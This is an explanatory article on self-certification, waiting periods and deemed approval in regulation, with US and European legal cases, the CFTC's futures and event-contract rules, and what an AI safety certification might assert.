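# Deemed approval and self-certification in regulating AI products

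## What are self-certification, waiting periods and deemed approval?

Self-certification is a company's formal statement to a regulator that its product meets the legal requirements. In many regimes, filing that statement starts a waiting period, a set number of days during which the company may not sell or use the product and the agency may object. Some laws also provide for deemed approval, which means that the product is treated as approved if the agency has not decided by the deadline. Governments apply these mechanisms to drug trials, landfills, futures contracts and medical gases, and some AI laws and bills now include them.

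Lawyers call an agency's failure to answer in time "administrative silence". In *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma describe a positive fiction, in which the law treats silence as approval, and a negative fiction, in which it treats silence as refusal. They add that no legal system uses only one.

Who decides that a product is safe (the company, an outside body or the agency) is a separate question from what happens if the agency doesn't respond. The two are easy to confuse because, in the familiar case of a new medicine, the agency makes the decision and the product stays off the market until it does. Other regimes combine the answers differently. The table sets out five regimes.

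| Regime | Who finds the product safe | If the agency says nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative approval | The agency | The product stays off the market | UK medicine licences |
| Deemed approval | The agency, or only the company if the deadline passes | The law treats the product as approved | US medical gases, after 60 days |
| No-objection clearance | The company, though the agency may object | The company may proceed, with no approval in hand | US drug trials, after 30 days |
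| Self-certification with no waiting period | The company | Nothing changes, since sales need no answer | Australian listed medicines |
| Deemed denial | The agency | The law treats the application as refused | Air-pollution permits around Los Angeles |

An outside body can make the finding instead in any of these rows. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes one such plan for AI, a proposal by the nonprofit Fathom for states to set up voluntary third-party panels that test and certify models. A panel's certificate would still not settle what happens when the agency doesn't respond.

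Affirmative approval and deemed denial look the same to shoppers, who can't buy the product until the regulator approves it, but they differ for the applicant. UK medicines rules allow a licence only if the licensing authority thinks, among other things, that the applicant has established that the product works. While the authority is still deciding, the applicant has nothing to appeal against. By contrast, South Coast AQMD's *Rule 215. Permits Deemed Denied* (1976), from the air-quality district for greater Los Angeles, lets an applicant treat a permit as denied once the deadline for a decision has passed, and appeal to a hearing board.

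Deemed approval and no-objection clearance also look alike, since the product goes ahead under both. For a medical gas, the US rule *When a submission is deemed granted* (2024), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny a company's certification. If it doesn't, the gas counts as having an approved application. For a drug trial, the same code's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) lets the sponsor's filing take effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The sponsor may then begin the trial, but the FDA has not approved the drug. The next section discusses whether that difference matters in court.

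### One filing, day by day

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to sell an AI system that reads chest X-rays, under a no-objection law with a 30-day waiting period. It files its certification on 1 June. Staff first check whether the file is complete, without judging the system's safety. A test report is missing, so the waiting period has not started. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Agency Decision Deadlines* works this way. It gives the state 90 days to decide on many landfill permits, but an application does not count as filed until the agency has received everything it requires.

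Larkfield sends the missing report on 8 June, and the 30-day waiting period begins. On 28 June, day 20, a reviewer asks how the system performs on children, which pauses the period with ten days left. Both the UK medicines rules and the French Public Health Code suspend the period until the applicant answers, and the French provision also suspends it for studies and site inspections. Larkfield replies on 10 July, the last ten days run, and the waiting period expires on 20 July, 49 days after the first submission.

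An agency that cannot finish in time may be tempted to find a gap in the application or ask another question to gain more time. Some laws limit such delays. The European Union's Services Directive, a 2006 law meant to help service businesses set up across borders, allows only one extension. The authority must justify it by the complexity of the application and notify the applicant before the original deadline (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013, *Silence is Golden?*).

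Larkfield hears nothing by 20 July and starts selling the next day. An outsider cannot tell from this whether anyone read the file. The staff may have studied it and been satisfied, never opened it, or had objections and deliberately let the deadline pass. The last has happened with gambling agreements between US states and Native American tribes. Under US law, the Secretary of the Interior has 45 days to decide on each agreement, after which it counts as approved to the extent that it is lawful. Washburn (2018), in *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure*, counts more than 75 times since 1996 that the Secretary let the deadline pass while sending a letter that set out legal objections.

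In September, hospitals report that Larkfield's system misses tumours. The agency issues a stay, an order that halts sales while it examines the product. The effect of a stay depends on the agency's legal powers. The medicines law of the Australian Government (2025) provides a fairly full set of powers. The health department's Secretary can suspend a listed medicine for up to six months, then extend the suspension by up to six more. A suspension takes effect at once if this is necessary to prevent a potential risk of death, serious illness or serious injury, and otherwise after at least 20 working days. The Secretary can also cancel the listing if the company's certifications appear incorrect, or if the company does not provide the documents needed to check them within 20 working days.

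A regulator that can only request a halt is weaker than one that can order it. In January 2025 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked an exchange to halt trading in two sports contracts it had certified while the agency reviewed them, and the exchange refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Decades ago, the FDA connected short review periods with the need for strong powers to intervene. Its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* defended the agency's clinical hold procedures as tailored to a process "that gives reviewers little time to decide". If a regulator has little time to review a product before sale, much of the protection has to come from the power to stop it afterwards.

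### Why legislatures choose these rules

Delay costs applicants money and keeps customers from benefiting from the product. The Polish Government's *Silent Approval Procedure* describes a typical complaint, that businesses had to wait for a formal decision even in straightforward cases. The OECD's *In-depth assessment of the business licensing system* covers 502 Romanian licences. For 69.3% of them, the business cannot act until the authority answers, so an official who does nothing stops it from starting.

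Staff shortages are another reason for such rules. An agency with more filings than it can review must either let a queue build up or let some filings through unread. A rule that treats silence as approval makes the second option official policy. One reform described in the OECD's *Towards a roadmap for simplifying business licensing procedures* combines sworn statements for low-risk activities with binding deadlines and rules on what happens if the agency does not respond. The government that introduced it credits the law with cutting the overall time for large projects by around 30%. But deadlines do not add staff, and Gersen points out in *Deadlines in administrative law* that when resources are limited, deadlines divert them from work that has no deadline.

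It is also hard to challenge an agency that does not act. US law requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time" by default, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes, and Congress can set firmer deadlines. But a court can order an agency to decide without being able to tell it what to decide, so the remedy for a missed deadline is essentially a new deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013). Some courts treat even a statutory deadline as only one factor in judging whether a delay is unreasonable. Under deemed approval, the application is approved when the deadline passes, so the applicant does not need to sue.

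The legislature gives up a reasoned finding by someone other than the seller. De Graaf and Hoogstra write that when a licence results from an authority's failure to respond, the applicant gets it without anyone having considered the public interest it exists to protect. Nobody has weighed the interests of neighbours, competitors and patients either, and they find it harder to protect those interests afterwards. During the drafting of the Services Directive, critics proposed deleting the tacit-approval clause, citing dangers to safety and public health, problems of proof and legal uncertainty.

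The clause survived with an exception for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest". But the same directive lets a country keep a licensing scheme only if such reasons justify it, so any scheme that a country may keep would seem to qualify for the exception too. De Graaf and Hoogstra think a government could legitimately argue this. They also report the German scholar Krajewski's reply that the two tests differ. A government must show that checking afterwards would not be enough in order to keep a licence, but to escape tacit approval it must show that an occasional approval by silence would defeat the licence's purpose. This reply works for licences where a rare mistake is tolerable, but not where a single mistake would be very harmful.

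Governments have mostly sided with the sceptics. Spain made approval by silence its general rule in the 1990s, then wrote so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal. Romania adopted "silence is consent" in 2003, excluding nuclear activities, firearms and explosives, drugs and national security, and the OECD found it in explicit use for only 2% of licences. This is partly because the Romanian law was badly drafted. Its scope was unclear, and courts often declined to treat silence as approval. But the exclusions were deliberate, covering areas where lawmakers judged unexamined approval too dangerous. The FDA's 30-day rule has a similar exclusion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1987), as amended, a trial that relies on an exception from informed consent may not begin without the agency's written authorisation.

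### Two kinds of error

A regulator can clear an unsafe product or delay a safe one. Every regime makes both errors, and which it makes more often depends largely on its rule for what happens when the regulator says nothing. Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect is.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 filings a year, 50 of them for unsafe products. Its staff have time to examine 200, picked at random, so the review share (the fraction of filings that staff examine in substance before the deadline) is 20%. Those 200 include about ten unsafe products, and the reviewers catch eight of them and never object to a safe one. If products can be sold unless the agency objects by the deadline, 42 unsafe products reach the market: the 40 that nobody examined and the two that reviewers missed. No safe product waits beyond the deadline. If products instead need the agency's explicit approval,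 the same staff doing the same reviews let through only two unsafe products, but 760 safe ones are still waiting when the deadline passes.

Affirmative approval and deemed denial are therefore more likely to delay safe products, though deemed denial is slightly better for applicants because they can appeal. Deemed approval, no-objection clearance and self-certification with no waiting period are more likely to clear unsafe products. This risk is greatest with self-certification, because the agency cannot object before sales begin.

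The tilt toward approval weakens as staff review a larger share of filings. If they examine every filing properly within the 30 days, no-objection clearance works much like affirmative approval by an agency that meets its deadlines. An agency worried about missing its deadline can even make a permissive regime restrictive by objecting to whatever it has not finished reading.

Which error is worse depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting* recommends requiring advance approval only where the potential harm is significant and irreversible and where regulating afterwards would not work. A recall may be good enough for a mislabelled vitamin pill, but the power to issue a stay helps little if a product has done its harm by the time the agency notices.

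### What an AI safety certification might assert

Probably no one can honestly sign a statement that an AI model is safe. Semafor's *View*, a column from August 2026, found little expectation that a model can truly be certified as safe, partly because people use AI in every industry and partly because safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes. A workable certification would need to cover a narrower claim.

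A self-certification might report that, on a given date and with a given method, the model scored below a set level on tasks related to building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. An agency with access to the model could in principle repeat the test. The certification might instead describe safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or security around the model's files. It is easy to check that a filter exists, but testing whether it holds up against people determined to get round it is much more open-ended.

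Or the company might certify that it has complied with its published safety framework, the document that says which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. This is a claim about the company's conduct, and the evidence is mostly in its own records. The company also wrote the framework, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. Certifications about internal controls would be similar. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company could certify that it has such controls without certifying anything about how its model behaves.

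Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the companies racing to ship AI products also decide whether those products are safe. Self-certification would leave that decision with the companies but give the agency a signed statement to hold them to. But if a developer truthfully certifies that its model passed five tests, and the model then causes a kind of harm that none of them measured, penalties for false certification do not apply because the statement was true.

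## Does an agency's silence count as approval in law?

In US law, an agency's silence ordinarily counts as neither approval nor denial. If the agency misses a deadline, the applicant still has no permit and the agency can still grant or deny one, unless the statute specifies another consequence for the delay.

The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to impose a consequence for an agency's missed deadline when Congress did not specify one. *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) concerned a law that gave the Secretary of Labor 120 days to rule on complaints about misuse of federal grants. The Secretary took longer, and the county argued that the power to rule had lapsed. The Court held that the deadline was meant to prompt the Secretary to act, not to limit the Secretary's authority. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the Commissioner of Social Security had until October 1993 to assign retired coal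 miners to companies that would pay for their health benefits. About 10,000 assignments came late. The companies claimed that the late assignments were void, but the Court upheld them.

In both cases the agency acted late and its opponent wanted the delay to end the matter. An applicant who hopes that a missed deadline has produced a permit faces the same difficulty, because Congress has often set deadlines without specifying what happens when they pass. In its 1978 recommendation *Time Limits on Agency Actions*, ACUS, the federal advisory body on agency procedure, reported substantial non-compliance with every statutory time limit it had studied. It urged Congress to state expressly whether people could enforce a time limit in court and, if so, what remedy they would get.

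Some US states treat an agency's silence as approval once a deadline passes, but limits on these rules may still leave the applicant without a permit on the expected day. Hawaii's permit law, in FindLaw's text, treats business and development permits as approved when the maximum review period ends, unless the agency was late because it lacked a quorum. Minnesota's law, in the version from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2017), excludes applications that need a public hearing or an environmental impact statement. An agency there can also decide that it needs more than 60 days, and no court may review that decision. In Vermont, if a zoning board doesn't rule within 45 days of a hearing, the application counts as approved on the 46th day. But according to the law firm DRM's *Does a Town's Delay in Issuing a Decision Mean the Zoning Permit*, courts seldom grant this remedy, and reserve it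 for cases that fit its purpose of curing indecision and deliberate or negligent inaction.

### Medical gases and mergers

Under the US rules on medical gases and on large mergers, a company may go ahead if the government does nothing during a waiting period, but the legal status the company gains is very different in the two cases.

Congress wrote the medical gas rule in 2012. Under the U.S. Code, a company files a short request that describes the gas and identifies the company and its manufacturing sites. The request counts as granted unless, within 60 days, the FDA finds that the gas is not a designated medical gas, that the request lacks necessary information, or that denying the request is necessary to protect public health. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the FDA to notify the applicant of the denial within the 60 days, so the request still counts as granted if the FDA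 finds a problem but doesn't send the notice in time.

When the period ends, the law treats the gas as a drug with an approved application for certain uses, such as oxygen for patients with too little of it in their blood and nitrous oxide for pain relief. The FDA does not need to judge those uses afresh, because Congress listed them in the statute. Congress also listed seven common gases, which must meet published standards, and let the FDA add others. The agency mainly has to check whether a product belongs on the list. The company then takes on the duties that come with an approved drug. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Certification, Postmarketing Safety Reporting, and Labeling* (2024) sets out those duties for medical gases, including how to make them and how to report safety problems after sale. Medical gases are probably about as favourable a case for deemed approval as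 there is, because the product is standard and someone other than the seller has already judged what it is good for.

Under a premerger notification system dating from 1976, companies planning a merger above certain sizes must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. Either agency can demand more documents during that time and extend the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. Only a court can extend it further. Once the wait ends, the companies may close the deal, but the U.S. Code's section on these filings does not treat the merger as approved. Under that section, an agency's failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" over the merger at any time. Even if the agencies end the wait early, their published notice covers only what they intend to do within the waiting period.

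Congress set a deadline for antitrust challenges to certain bank mergers. After the Federal Reserve approves one, anyone who wants to challenge it under the antitrust laws must sue before the earliest date on which the banks could complete it. The suit then halts the merger unless the court orders otherwise. If the Justice Department misses the deadline, it can no longer bring such a case, whereas letting the waiting period pass in an ordinary merger does not legally prevent it from suing later.

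### Can a court review silence?

When an agency openly approves something, it has to give reasons, and a court can set the approval aside if the reasons are bad. If the agency says nothing, there may be no decision to set aside. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, faced this problem in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007).

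Verizon asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. Under the statute, the request would count as granted if the FCC didn't deny it in time. The four sitting commissioners split two against two on a draft order that would have granted part of the request, and when the deadline passed, the whole request was granted. When competitors sued, the D.C. Circuit held that Congress, not the FCC, had granted the request, so there was no agency action to review. The competitors objected that the FCC could now avoid review of any request it wanted to grant by not acting. The judges accepted that this followed from the statute, but saw no sign that the commissioners had abused it.

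The same problem arose with electricity bills in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016). US utilities file wholesale rate changes with the commission (FERC), and the changes take effect after 60 days unless FERC intervenes. In February 2014 ISO New England, the nonprofit that runs the region's electricity markets, held an auction to secure generating capacity three years ahead. Too few suppliers competed, so backup pricing rules applied, and the region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion over one year.

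The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut complained that suppliers had exploited their market power. FERC asked ISO New England for more information and received it on 17 July. The commissioners then split evenly between two who wanted to examine whether the rates were reasonable and two who would have approved them. On 16 September FERC's secretary announced that the rates had taken effect by operation of law. When the objectors asked for a rehearing, the secretary replied that FERC had issued no order that it could rehear.

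The D.C. Circuit dismissed the objectors' case because FERC acts by majority vote, so a tied vote was not an act of the Commission. The objectors also argued that FERC had a duty to reject the rates, because the Federal Power Act declares unreasonable rates unlawful. The court read this as a general declaration that did not require FERC to do anything about a particular filing. FERC's chairperson had claimed that the Commission could not examine the rates at all if the auction had followed the agreed procedure, a view the judges called "questionable at best". But they thought that any unfairness came from the statute and that only Congress could fix it.

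In 2018 Congress made FERC's silence count as approval in some cases. If FERC misses the 60-day deadline for acting on a proposed rate because its commissioners split two to two or because it lacks a quorum, its failure to act counts as an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation of their views on the record. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), electricity generators argued that a split commission has no reasons of its own, so a court must always find such an order arbitrary. The Third Circuit replied that this would let any objector defeat such a rate simply by suing. It looked for the agency's reasoning in the commissioners' statements, applied the usual deferential standard, and upheld the new pricing rule.

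It can also be hard to tell when silence became an order, which matters because objectors have only 30 days to seek a rehearing. In the D.C. Circuit's *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the 60th day after the final filing for a new south-eastern power market was Sunday, 10 October 2021. On 13 October FERC announced that the proposal had taken effect on 12 October. The objectors asked for a rehearing on 12 November. FERC rejected their requests as late because it counted the period for a decision as ending on 11 October. It conceded that it had never explained in an order how to calculate the deadline. The court granted the objectors' petition in part and sent the case back.

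The 2018 change would probably not help if FERC had all its commissioners and nobody read the filing, because it applies to split votes and missing quorums. It also depends on commissioners who can explain what they thought of the proposal.

A statute can also allow review by limiting what silence approves. If the Secretary of the Interior lets the deadline pass on a gambling agreement between a state and a tribe, the agreement is approved only so far as it complies with the gaming statute. The D.C. Circuit has read this limit as requiring the Secretary to reject unlawful agreements, so a court can review a decision to let the deadline pass. In *West Flagler Associates, Ltd. v. Haaland* (2023), two Florida casino companies challenged an agreement on online sports betting that had taken effect this way. A lower court had set the agreement aside, but the D.C. Circuit compared its text with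 the statute and upheld it.

The judges could do this without any reasons from the Secretary because the dispute was about what the agreement and the statute meant. Whether an electricity price is reasonable or a product is safe depends much more on evidence and expert judgement, and courts usually start from the agency's findings on such questions. A deemed certification for a medical gas would probably be hard to challenge because, by the reasoning in *Sprint Nextel*, the statute grants it and the FDA's later letter only confirms it.

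### Injury claims

Court review concerns whether a clearance is valid. An injured customer may care more about whether the company can use the clearance as a defence. The two main US cases on this question involve Medtronic medical devices, and they had different outcomes because the FDA had examined the devices in different ways.

The federal medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. Manufacturers argue that a state court imposes such a requirement when it awards damages for a defective design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker's lead, the wire to the heart, as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, noting that this kind of review focused on equivalence,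 not safety, and took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval. The FDA had also stressed that its clearance did not endorse the lead's safety.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The device had full approval, which requires the FDA to weigh safety and effectiveness and forbids the maker to make design changes that affect safety without permission. The Court held 8–1 that the approval imposed federal requirements specific to the device, and that federal law barred Riegel's claims because they would add to those requirements. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems for devices, not to end lawsuits by injured patients. Under the majority's rule, patients can still sue under state law when a maker breaches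 the federal requirements.

Neither case involved an agency's silence. But if a clearance after 20 hours of review did not block Lohr's claims, the end of a waiting period should not block a claim either. The effect of deemed approval is less clear, since a company could argue that a product the law treats as approved should get the same legal protection as one the agency actually approved. This argument would probably fail for a medical gas company, because the clause that decided *Riegel* covers devices and a medical gas is a drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. For other products, a legislature could prevent this dispute by stating in the statute whether silence affects liability.

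People injured by a falsely certified product may be unable to sue over the false certification itself. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that the FDA had cleared the bone screws that injured them only because a consultant had lied to it. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue under state law for the lie, because punishing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's job, though they could still bring ordinary claims over a defective product. An agency that never examines a certification may never discover the fraud it is responsible for punishing.

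### Taking a clearance back

A clearance given without reasons is in one respect easier to undo than a reasoned one. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a US agency that changes its position must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, and an agency that stayed silent made none. But the case also requires a fuller explanation where people have seriously relied on the old position, and a company that has built a factory since the deadline passed will argue that it did.

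The bigger obstacle is usually the heavier burden of proof or slower procedure that the agency faces once the deadline has passed. FERC can reject a newly filed rate that isn't just and reasonable. The Third Circuit explains that after the rate takes effect, anyone who wants to replace it must show that the existing rate is unreasonable and that the alternative is reasonable. Under the 2018 change, a tied vote therefore gives the utility more than a temporary advantage.

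For medical gases, the U.S. Code lets the FDA revoke a certification if the request contained a material omission or falsification. This power does not cover an honest request that the FDA should have denied. The agency can still withdraw or suspend approval as it can for any other drug, but withdrawal normally requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A reviewer who spots a danger to public health within the 60-day limit can stop the gas with a letter of denial, but after that the agency has to start proceedings against an approved drug.

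Minnesota's law has a similar gap. It still lets an agency suspend or revoke a licence granted by silence if the holder breaks the applicable laws or rules. It does not mention a holder who follows every rule but whose application a careful official would have refused.

Under the gaming statute, the Secretary's silence never counts as approval of the unlawful parts of an agreement, so errors of law, at least, don't require revocation. But the state and the tribe may not know which parts are valid until a court rules. The letters of objection that the Secretary sends while letting the deadline pass add to the uncertainty, and Washburn asks how much deference, if any, courts owe them.

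Merger cases show that an agency's unlimited right to act later can still be hard to use. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it proceed, then challenged it in court in 2020. The agency lost in November 2025, when a judge found it had not shown that Facebook, now called Meta, still held a monopoly. The law had not stopped the agency from suing eight years later, but the market had changed in the meantime.

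### Tacit authorisation in Europe

European countries treat an agency's silence as approval across whole areas of administration. Article 13(4) of the EU's Services Directive makes this the default for the service licences the directive covers. A country can depart from the rule for public-interest reasons, which can include the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive does not apply to several sensitive sectors, including healthcare, transport, financial services and gambling.

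For more than a century, silence from a French authority generally meant refusal. A law of November 2013 made two months' silence mean acceptance, starting in November 2014 for national bodies and a year later for local ones. But it excluded most requests for money, and any case where silent acceptance would conflict with France's international and European commitments, national security or public order. It also let the government add exceptions by decree, on grounds as broad as good administration, and dozens of decrees followed. Critics complained that the exceptions outnumbered the procedures under the rule, and that people had to check an official list to learn what silence meant in their case.

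In 2005, Italy amended its 1990 law on administrative procedure so that an authority's silence on an application generally counts as acceptance. Exceptions include matters involving the environment, cultural heritage, defence, public security, immigration, health and public safety. For many activities, a business instead files a certified notice and can start work the same day. The authority then usually has 60 days to check the notice and stop the activity if it does not meet the requirements.

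Italian courts have disagreed about whether silence can approve an application that breaks the rules. In 2022 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in a building case that silence can do so, and that the authority would then have to annul the permit to undo it. The US rule for gambling agreements is the opposite. The Italian ruling gives the applicant more certainty and leaves the authority that missed the deadline to correct any mistakes.

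Both countries also limit how long authorities have to correct a decision. A French authority can withdraw a decision that gave someone rights, including a silent acceptance, only if the decision was unlawful. When it acts on its own initiative, it must do so within four months. If a lawful activity proves dangerous after that, the authority must rely on whatever other powers it has over the activity. Italy capped the period for annulment at 18 months in 2015 and has shortened it since. French authorities can withdraw a decision obtained by fraud at any time, and Italy lifts its cap for false declarations established by a final criminal judgment. Because a silent approval leaves the holder with no document to show a bank or an inspector, both countries let applicants request a certificate that the deadline has passed.

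There is little evidence about the results. The experience of France, Spain and Romania mostly shows how far governments retreated from a general rule of approval by silence as they made exceptions for cases where they did not trust it. It does not show whether activities approved by silence caused more harm than activities that officials had examined.

EU law also limits tacit approval in a way that national governments cannot override. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgian rules on tacit permits breached several environmental directives, including ones on waste and groundwater. Those directives required authorities to examine each application individually, and an authority that stays silent may not have examined anything. This objection does not apply if EU legislation itself provides for tacit approval, as the AI Act does for some tests of AI systems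 in real-world conditions.

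## How does self-certification work in US futures and prediction markets?

A US futures exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law, and trading can start the next business day without any reply from the agency. Congress set up this system in 2000, and exchanges have since used it to list contracts on subjects including elections, hit albums and football games.

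A futures contract sets a price now for something that changes hands later. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an airline using one to lock in the cost of jet fuel, while a speculator might bet that the cost will fall. Event contracts, which go through the same filing system, typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders see about a 60% chance. Exchanges that specialise in event contracts, such as Kalshi, are called prediction markets.

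The CFTC usually leaves an exchange's contracts until after trading starts, but it examines the exchange in advance, because exchanges must register before they can offer contracts to the public. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency's June proposal for new event contract rules, reports 28 applications from trading venues over the previous year. The agency had approved seven and was still considering the other 21.

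### Approval before 2000

When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it required exchanges to show that each new futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The agency took this to include an economic-purpose test. Under its 1975 guidance, an exchange had to show that commercial users could reasonably expect to use the contract more than occasionally to hedge against price changes or to discover prices.

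The test had critics from the start. In 1976 an advisory committee told the CFTC that it should refuse a contract only if it found that trading would be against the public interest. The committee reasoned that a contract nobody needs generally fails to attract traders. In 1982 some exchanges asked Congress to repeal or amend the test, and the Minneapolis Grain Exchange called the approval process "very costly and time consuming". Congress kept the test, but the CFTC loosened its guidance in 1992 and again in 1999. By then the agency had approved futures on consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta.

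The CFTC now argues that the economic purpose test had little relevance, because the agency never prohibited a futures contract for failing it. But this record doesn't prove that the test had no effect, because an exchange would probably not have submitted a contract it expected to fail. The CFTC also had a reason to play down the test, since it was proposing a looser standard for event contracts.

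The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 abolished both the test and the need for approval. Exchanges no longer have to persuade the agency that a contract is acceptable, and the agency must find a reason if it wants to stop one.

### From filing to trading

Part 40 of the CFTC's regulations sets out the procedures, which combine self-certification, no-objection clearance and deemed approval. The last row of the table is based on a final rule that the CFTC approved on 4 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

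| Rule | What happens | Waiting period | If the CFTC does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2 | The exchange certifies a new product | One business day | Trading goes ahead |
| 40.3 | The exchange asks for approval of a new product | 45 days, which the CFTC can extend | The rule treats the product as approved |
| 40.6 | The exchange certifies a change to its rules | Ten business days | The change takes effect |
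| 40.11 | The CFTC reviews an event contract | None, though the review can last 90 days | The contract may stay listed |

Most new products go through Rule 40.2 or Rule 40.3. A filing under Rule 40.2 must concisely explain the product's terms and how the product complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US derivatives law. The Act's "core principles" for exchanges include listing only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and monitoring trading for manipulation and price distortion. The exchange is therefore certifying a legal judgement about its own product, which competent lawyers could dispute and an agency can hardly examine in one business day.

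If CFTC staff later have doubts, the agency can stay the listing under Rule 40.2(c), but only while it pursues a case over a false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. If it just wants more time to review the contract, it must therefore open a formal proceeding against the exchange. The agency can also bring an enforcement action if it thinks the exchange has broken a core principle.

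Under Rule 40.3, an exchange can ask for approval instead of self-certifying. The CFTC must approve the contract unless it finds that the contract would break the law. If the agency doesn't answer within 45 days, the contract is treated as approved, though the agency can take another 45 days if the product is novel or complex. Exchanges seek approval for certainty. When the CFTC adopted its event contract rule in 2011, it explained that approval would assure an exchange that the agency had reviewed the contract and did not object. If a contract is approved only because the deadline passed, the exchange gets the legal status without that assurance.

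Changes to an exchange's rules go through Rule 40.6, which gives the CFTC ten business days to review them. During that time the agency can stay a change for up to 90 days if it raises novel or complex issues, comes with an inadequate explanation or may conflict with the Act. The agency must then invite public comment. If the agency hasn't objected by the end of the stay, the change takes effect.

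Exchanges must wait longer to change a rule than to launch a product. One reason may be that a rule change can hurt traders who already hold positions. The system is strictest for futures on the agricultural commodities that the Act lists, where an exchange still needs the CFTC's approval before it materially changes a contract's terms.

A product may also fall outside the agency's authority. The CFTC's rules (2011) suspend the time limits for both certifications and approval requests while regulators settle who has jurisdiction over a novel derivative.

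### Event contracts and the public interest

Event contracts have tested this system more than other products, because people often object to their subject as well as to how they work. In March 2010 an exchange called Media Derivatives asked the CFTC to approve contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. The agency checked whether anyone could manipulate the figures, and noted that an independent company would collect them and that the exchange's rules barred studio staff who compiled them from trading. It approved the contracts in June. A month later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which excluded box-office receipts from the commodities futures can cover, and the contracts never traded.

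The same law created the Special Rule, which lets the CFTC block an event contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The agency can add similar activities to that list by regulation. Blanche Lincoln, the senator who wrote the provision, told the Senate that contracts on events like the Super Bowl would "be used solely for gambling". In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, she instead described the Super Bowl as an event with "strong commercial value", because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hotels.

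The CFTC implemented the Special Rule in 2011 through Rule 40.11. The text of Rule 40.11 appears to ban event contracts in the five categories outright. But it also gives the agency 90 days to review a contract that may fall into one of them, and the CFTC has made a separate public-interest finding each time it has blocked contracts under the rule. The agency must ask the exchange to suspend the contract during the review, and must issue an order approving or disapproving the contract at the end.

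The CFTC has rarely used this procedure. It counts three reviews since 2011, and the Congressional Research Service describes another that began in January 2025. In a 2012 order, the agency blocked election contracts that the North American Derivatives Exchange had certified. The CFTC's current leadership thinks the order's reasoning was wrong.

In 2020 the CFTC opened a review of contracts that an exchange called ErisX had certified on the winner, point spread and total points of National Football League games. CFTC staff drafted an order that would have blocked the contracts as gaming, but ErisX withdrew its certification before the commissioners voted. The withdrawal, which the agency dates to 2021, kept the contracts off the market without a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

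Kalshi fought the CFTC over contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It had certified the contracts, and the CFTC blocked them in 2023. The agency reasoned that trading them was itself gaming because traders stake money on an election. It also found that the trading involved unlawful activity because many states prohibit bets on elections. To assess the public interest, it revived a form of the economic-purpose test and found that the contracts lacked value for hedging or pricing. It added that they might undermine the integrity of elections.

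Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal district court in Washington overturned the order. The court held that a contract involves gaming only if the underlying event does. Kalshi's contracts involved elections and control of Congress, which are neither games nor illegal. On this reading, the Special Rule does not let the CFTC block an election contract, even if the agency thinks the contract is very harmful. The agency appealed, but dropped the appeal after the 2024 presidential election and a change of leadership.

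The January 2025 review covered one contract on which teams would win certain sports championships and another on which town would host the winners' celebration. The exchange refused to suspend trading, as noted earlier, and the CFTC took no action to bar the contracts.

These cases give the CFTC a reason not to object. When it blocked Kalshi's contracts, it had to defend its reasoning in court and lost. An agency that lets a contract trade without comment faces much less risk of a lawsuit, since courts find it hard to review a failure to object.

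### More contracts, fewer staff

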